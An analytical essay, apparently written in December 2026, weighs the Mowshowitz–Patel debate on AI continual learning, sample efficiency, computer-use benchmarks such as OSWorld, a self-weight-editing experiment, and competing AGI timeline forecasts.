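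More computing power cannot produce more feedback from a particular employer. If an editor gets 300 corrections in six months, a model that needs 10,000 to learn the same things will fall short, however large the data centre is. Greenblatt expects AI companies to make up for models' need for so many examples with tricks such as building many practice environments and having a model learn a skill once for use everywhere. Those tricks are of little use for learning one podcaster's taste, which requires a model to learn more from each correction.

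Mowshowitz reached a similar view in October 2025. He called sample efficiency the "actual important difference" and doubted that continual learning was a distinct thing. He wrote that he saw ways around the problem but would not describe them. He called making models learn more like brains "very doable" and put his price at $100 million or more. In June he had also declined to give AI companies more free advice, about computer use. Readers cannot assess these ideas, or the workaround he censored. Most of the remedies he has published are ways to store lessons and do little to help a model learn more from each one.

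### A model that edits itself

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which a model changed its own weights without ordinary training. The researchers gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, tools to read and alter its weights, and a limited number of test runs. The software blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning and experiment.

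In five of the first eight sessions that ended with a check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Size seems to matter a great deal, since a model from the same family with 9 billion weights could no longer solve any of the test problems after editing itself.

The best edit raised a single setting by the same amount in many layers, and fewer answers then ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. On one problem, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times. The edit seems to have done more to stop such repetition than to teach the model mathematics. Each session also started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another as an employee's would. The model also had graded answers to work from, which it would not have when learning an employer's taste. The result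 is still striking because the model diagnosed and fixed its own fault without a training run, but this is far from learning which clips Patel likes.

### Who could afford personal weights?

Even a method that worked might be too expensive for a business of Patel's size. A server has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, so it handles many requests at once to share each read among them. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 requests at a time. A large company could send its own version that many requests, but a single user with a personal set of weights might use computing power a hundred times less efficiently, or worse.

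Patel makes an exception for low-rank adapters such as LoRA, because many users can share the main weights while each keeps a small add-on. Notes and examples avoid the problem altogether. So even if full weight updates turn out to be the best way to learn a job, small firms may still rely on remedies like those Mowshowitz proposes.

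## How much delay does Mowshowitz grant?

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* gives no number of years for the delay. Mowshowitz comes closest to giving one when he responds to two bets that Patel would accept at even odds. Patel chose 2028 for an AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, and 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Mowshowitz is inclined to take the other side of both bets, assuming that each date means the end of the year, though he says they would need to flesh out the details of the second.

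"The other side" could in principle mean later rather than earlier, but the earlier reading fits better. Extending a deadline to the end of the year helps only the person who bets that the thing will happen, and Mowshowitz spends most of the post arguing that the obstacles are solvable. If T is the date when human-like on-the-job learning arrives, he is then saying that

P(T ≤ end of 2032) > 1/2

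That puts his median before the end of 2032, at most seven and a half years after he wrote. It could be in 2027 or in the autumn of 2032. Neither date implies a particular delay to AGI, because a missing ability delays AGI only if it arrives after everything else AGI needs. If the other pieces took until 2033, a solution in 2032 would cause no delay.

Mowshowitz also writes that "this particular issue" probably won't be much of a bottleneck for long. The remark comes at the end of his discussion of computer use (AI operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard), so he may have meant only computer use, not continual learning. Just before it, he concedes that there are other potential roadblocks and that, with those included, "you can't be that much more optimistic", so he does seem to grant some delay.

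Elsewhere in the post, he guesses that learning the way people do would require a technique on the level of the one behind reasoning models, which he says took about two years. Two years from June 2025 is mid-2027. He doesn't make this calculation himself, so it only hints at what he had in mind.

### Why Patel expected computer use to be slow

Patel was betting against Bricken and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas. They had told him that by the end of 2026 a user should be able to ask an AI to do their taxes. It would search the user's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the return. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives three reasons to expect this to take longer.

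One is slow feedback. For example, the developer has to wait two hours to find out whether the model did a two-hour task right. That allows at most twelve successive rounds of attempt and correction a day, however many copies run in parallel. Images and video also take more computing power to process than text.

Mowshowitz answers that an accountant's work splits into smaller pieces that somebody can check, and that people rarely work for hours on anything they can't verify. A developer could train a model on those pieces separately. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in very short actions such as clicking buttons and finding menus, where models need "lots of 9s" of reliability. High reliability matters because errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its chance of completing 250 steps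 is 8% at 99% reliability per step, 78% at 99.9% and 98% at 99.99%.

Dong (2026) shows in *OSWorld-Pro* that this kind of splitting is practical. The test divides over 300 computer tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task, and language models judge whether an agent has met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, against 83.4% on the original test, which grades only the end result. The finer grading also shows where agents go wrong, for example by misplacing clicks. But someone has to write the subgoals, and an agent could meet every one and still miss a receipt that nobody thought to list.

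Patel's next reason is a shortage of data. The internet has plenty of text but no comparable record of people using computers. He quotes Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, comparing the problem to training GPT-4 on the text available in 1980. He considers whether models could write millions of toy programs to practise on, but doubts this would work quickly.

Mowshowitz calls the problem highly solvable but doesn't share his solutions. Others have since tried something like the toy programs. Researchers at Microsoft Research, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and elsewhere have trained agents on simulated computers, and even GPT-6 Astra gets some of the tasks wrong, according to 机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026). So developers no longer depend entirely on recordings of people at work.

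### Two years or four months?

Patel's remaining reason is that ideas that look simple in hindsight can take years to get working. His example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which learned through RL to work through a problem in text before answering. He counts two years from the launch of GPT-4 to the release of o1. Mowshowitz accepts two years for finding the idea, committing to it and building it. But he says that only about four months passed between knowing that the idea worked and fully implementing it.

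Both men round up the gap between GPT-4 and o1. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December 2024, so the gap was eighteen months to the preview and just under twenty-one to the full version. Release dates cannot confirm the four months, because that period began with an internal event at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz gives no source for the figure.

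Eighteen months is also a better comparison than four for continual learning, because the four-month figure leaves out the search for an idea that works, which was still going on in June 2025. Even eighteen months may be too short. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 podcast debate, Greenblatt told Patel that researchers could probably have got interesting results by applying the same method to GPT-3, which dates from 2020. If so, a workable idea went unused for about four years. He blames the wait on bugs, badly chosen settings and easier gains elsewhere.

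That history supports Patel's view, though its causes lend some support to Mowshowitz. More computing power lets researchers succeed with imperfect settings, and AI that writes code with fewer bugs would shorten the work. Mowshowitz expected these problems to receive far more resources than o1 did, and he thought the missing insights were no harder to find.

### Computer use in late 2026

The original OSWorld test contains 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. Humans score 72.4%, according to gentic.news. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the best models had gone from about 15% to 65–70% in a year. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a specialised agent at 90.2%.

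Those tasks are much shorter than preparing a tax return. Agents needed fewer than 30 steps on average, compared with more than 250 in the successor test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Most tasks in the newer test require information from at least two applications or services. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that it has 108 workflows and that the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. That is close to the two hours Patel had in mind.

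*Computer use is far from solved* (Steelman Labs, 2026) reports that the best model completed only 20.6% of these workflows in July 2026, and gives filing taxes in a government portal as an example of what agents could not yet do. It also calls larger models and more tokens a dead end, but scores soon rose considerably. Steel's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% for full completion and 77.9% with partial credit. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run, so the apparent doubling is approximate.

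Patel was right that long attempts slow down training, but agents have also become faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. At 40 minutes per attempt, a developer could fit 36 successive rounds of practice into a day, rather than the twelve that two-hour attempts allow.

Fable 5.1 earned more than three quarters of the marks but finished fewer than half the workflows. That gap matters for the tax bet because a tax return that is 78% complete is not much use. Patel's task is also much longer, since a 40-hour week contains 25 stretches of 1.6 hours. To have an even chance of completing all 25 without help, an AI would need to be about 97% reliable on each.

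Mowshowitz only requires an AI to do taxes as well as a competent person. One commenter thought the risk of fines and jail would keep people from using AI for their taxes. Mowshowitz replied that almost nobody with complicated taxes files a fully accurate return, and that accountants at a prestigious firm once left out his city tax. An AI could also ask its user about odd cases, as an accountant does.

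Douglas and Bricken will probably miss their deadline at the end of this month, since they were forecasting reliable agents. Patel's 2028 still looks reasonable. If full completion keeps rising at close to its pace since July, Mowshowitz is more likely to win that bet. The main uncertainty is how well the scores carry over to real life. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 self-hosted websites, while Patel's AI would have to deal with real sites and suppliers who don't answer their email.

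An AI that can do taxes would not settle the argument about continual learning. A competent person can do a company's taxes the first time they see its books, so the task requires little of the gradual learning that Patel values in his editors. This is why he could put the milestones for taxes and continual learning four years apart.

### Kokotajlo's route to 2028

Mowshowitz doubts that the milestones can be so far apart. If AI can do taxes in 2028, he writes, then 2029 and 2030 "look pretty weird". He quotes Kokotajlo's comment on Patel's essay to explain why.

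Kokotajlo thinks an AI able to do the taxes would be roughly as advanced as the "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027*, a system that programs better than any person, though he admits that the comparison may be too rough. He expected a superhuman coder in early 2028, a year later than he did when he wrote that forecast. He expects such a system to speed up research on algorithms and lead to fully automated AI research, which would speed up progress further. An idea that looks likely to arrive in 2032 would then arrive later in 2028. He put the chance of flexible online learning by the end of that year at 50%.

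If a problem needs Y more years of research at the ordinary pace, and automation makes research s times as fast, the wait shrinks to Y/s. From early 2028 to the middle of 2032 is about four and a half years. To fit that much research into the rest of 2028, it would have to go about five times as fast.

Greenblatt expects almost exactly that. His median is four or five years' worth of AI progress in the year after AI matches the top human experts at AI research. But he puts full automation of that research at around 2030 or 2031, and his median for AI that beats people at learning any job is around 2033. The same mechanism therefore gives him a date close to Patel's. He and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about when AI will be able to do the research.

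In December 2025, Patel objected that a system without a child's ability to learn is very unlikely to invent it, and that objection applies to this route too. He compared the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume, because a million copies of a deficient researcher would all have the same flaw.

His reply is persuasive if research depends on the kind of learning the models lack. Good researchers develop their judgement over years of failed experiments, and a model with frozen weights can't do that between sessions. But a researcher can build a machine with abilities the researcher lacks, and such models have since produced original research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models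 solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing before release.

In the 2026 debate, Patel himself described how training could in effect let a model practise inventing continual learning. A developer could ask the model to build a small system that improves as it plays the same game repeatedly, and reward the model for succeeding. Patel said progress in mathematics had strongly shaped his intuition about what such training can do.

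He still doubted that this would produce new ways of thinking about a problem. He gave the example of scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training data, because researchers need longer to find out whether an idea of that kind works. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is shallower than mathematics, its improvements usually add up, and researchers can see when they are halfway to a goal. But he conceded that AI may struggle most with decisions about very large experiments, which a company can run only a few times. Introducing the episode, Patel wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up is plausible, which differs greatly from Patel's view in December.

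Kokotajlo's route also has a problem specific to on-the-job learning, which is slow to test. Researchers can find out within an hour whether a learning method works in a game, but finding out whether a model can absorb an office's preferences over six months takes six months, or a very good simulation of the office. Automated researchers might therefore solve continual learning in games quickly and take much longer to solve the on-the-job learning Patel cares about.

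### How long might a discovery take?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives long timelines a high probability in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. But he thinks continual learning is the sort of limit that holds until somebody discovers "a magic trick". He gives RL on chains of reasoning as an example of such a trick.

If he is right, we can infer little from slow progress so far about how much longer the wait will be. If the chance of a discovery is the same every year, Patel's even odds by the end of 2032 mean about 9% a year, and Kokotajlo's even odds by the end of 2028 mean about 18%. The eighteen months since they wrote hardly help us choose between these rates, because the chance of no discovery in that time was 87% at Patel's rate and 74% at Kokotajlo's.

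Neither Kokotajlo nor Patel thinks the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on a sharp rise once AI automates research. Patel expects a fall after 2030, because developers have been increasing the computing power for training more than fourfold a year and can't keep that up. He calls this "this decade or bust", though he also thought seven years was plenty of time for a breakthrough, since GPT-1 had appeared only seven years earlier.

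*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is closer to Buterin's view, arguing that learning through weight changes may be nearer than most people assume. Patel expects more gradual progress. In December 2025 he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He thought AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. That range, roughly 2030 to 2035, includes his earlier date of 2032.

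Karpathy's estimate is a little longer. When Patel raised continual learning and other missing abilities in October 2025, Karpathy said the problems felt like a decade's work, based on about 15 years of watching predictions about AI. Transformer reports that he has also said the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. If both estimates are right, those papers will come out only every two or three years.

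Mowshowitz replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a decade "seems like an eternity to me on this". He found it less strange as an estimate for full AGI, though still slow. He thought it rather crazy to expect the ten years after 2025 to resemble the ten before, because AI was already speeding up AI research. But his own timelines had become modestly longer, as he had discussed a month earlier in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* (2025). The episode's description attributes the change to developments such as GPT-5 and does not mention continual learning.

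Douglas made the boldest forecast, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, the forecast has not come true by Patel's standard. On 7 August 2026, Patel still wrote of continual learning as something yet to come. Chan also treated widespread continual learning as a future development in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, at that year's ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. But "satisfying" is vague, and models that improve by keeping notes might satisfy somebody who cares only about results, as Mowshowitz largely does.

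### Does AI need examples of every skill?

In August 2026, Mowshowitz commented on Patel's debate with Greenblatt and was happily surprised that Patel had not said "continual learning". He thought Patel's doubts now rested on a different idea, that AI learns a skill only from many examples of that skill with checkable answers. On this view, AI might combine those skills into something modestly new, but progress would depend on collecting examples one skill at a time. Mowshowitz thinks this is wrong even for current models.

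In the debate, Patel mostly emphasized the importance of data. He argued that expert examples explain much of the improvement in coding, and he cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize. He doubted that a model could learn to run a chip factory or persuade Congress without data from those settings. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps ten or twenty times as much on computing power as on data, and that AI now does much of the work of building practice environments. Patel compared data to oil, which makes up a small share of the economy even though the economy would halt without it.

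Greenblatt mainly answered that developers could train a model in many environments where it has to adapt quickly, and that it would then also adapt quickly in workplaces it had never seen. He sees the beginnings of this in programming. He estimates that in about an hour, a current model can understand a large codebase as well as a person does after a few weeks, while models from a couple of years earlier could understand it only as well as a person does after about a day. Current models still don't match someone who has worked on the code for two years.

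Mowshowitz somewhat overstates the change. Patel was still arguing for continual learning in his essay of 7 August, and his worry about examples is closely related, because a model that could learn a skill at work would not need examples of it beforehand. When Greenblatt said that smart people pick up unfamiliar fields if they get time to practise, Patel agreed and said that this experience was perhaps what he was arguing for. The disagreement has moved from whether models can remember what they learn to how far their skills transfer. If Greenblatt is right about transfer, one general improvement could let models do many new jobs at once, but if Patel is right, each kind of work will have to wait for its own data, and the delay may have no single end date.
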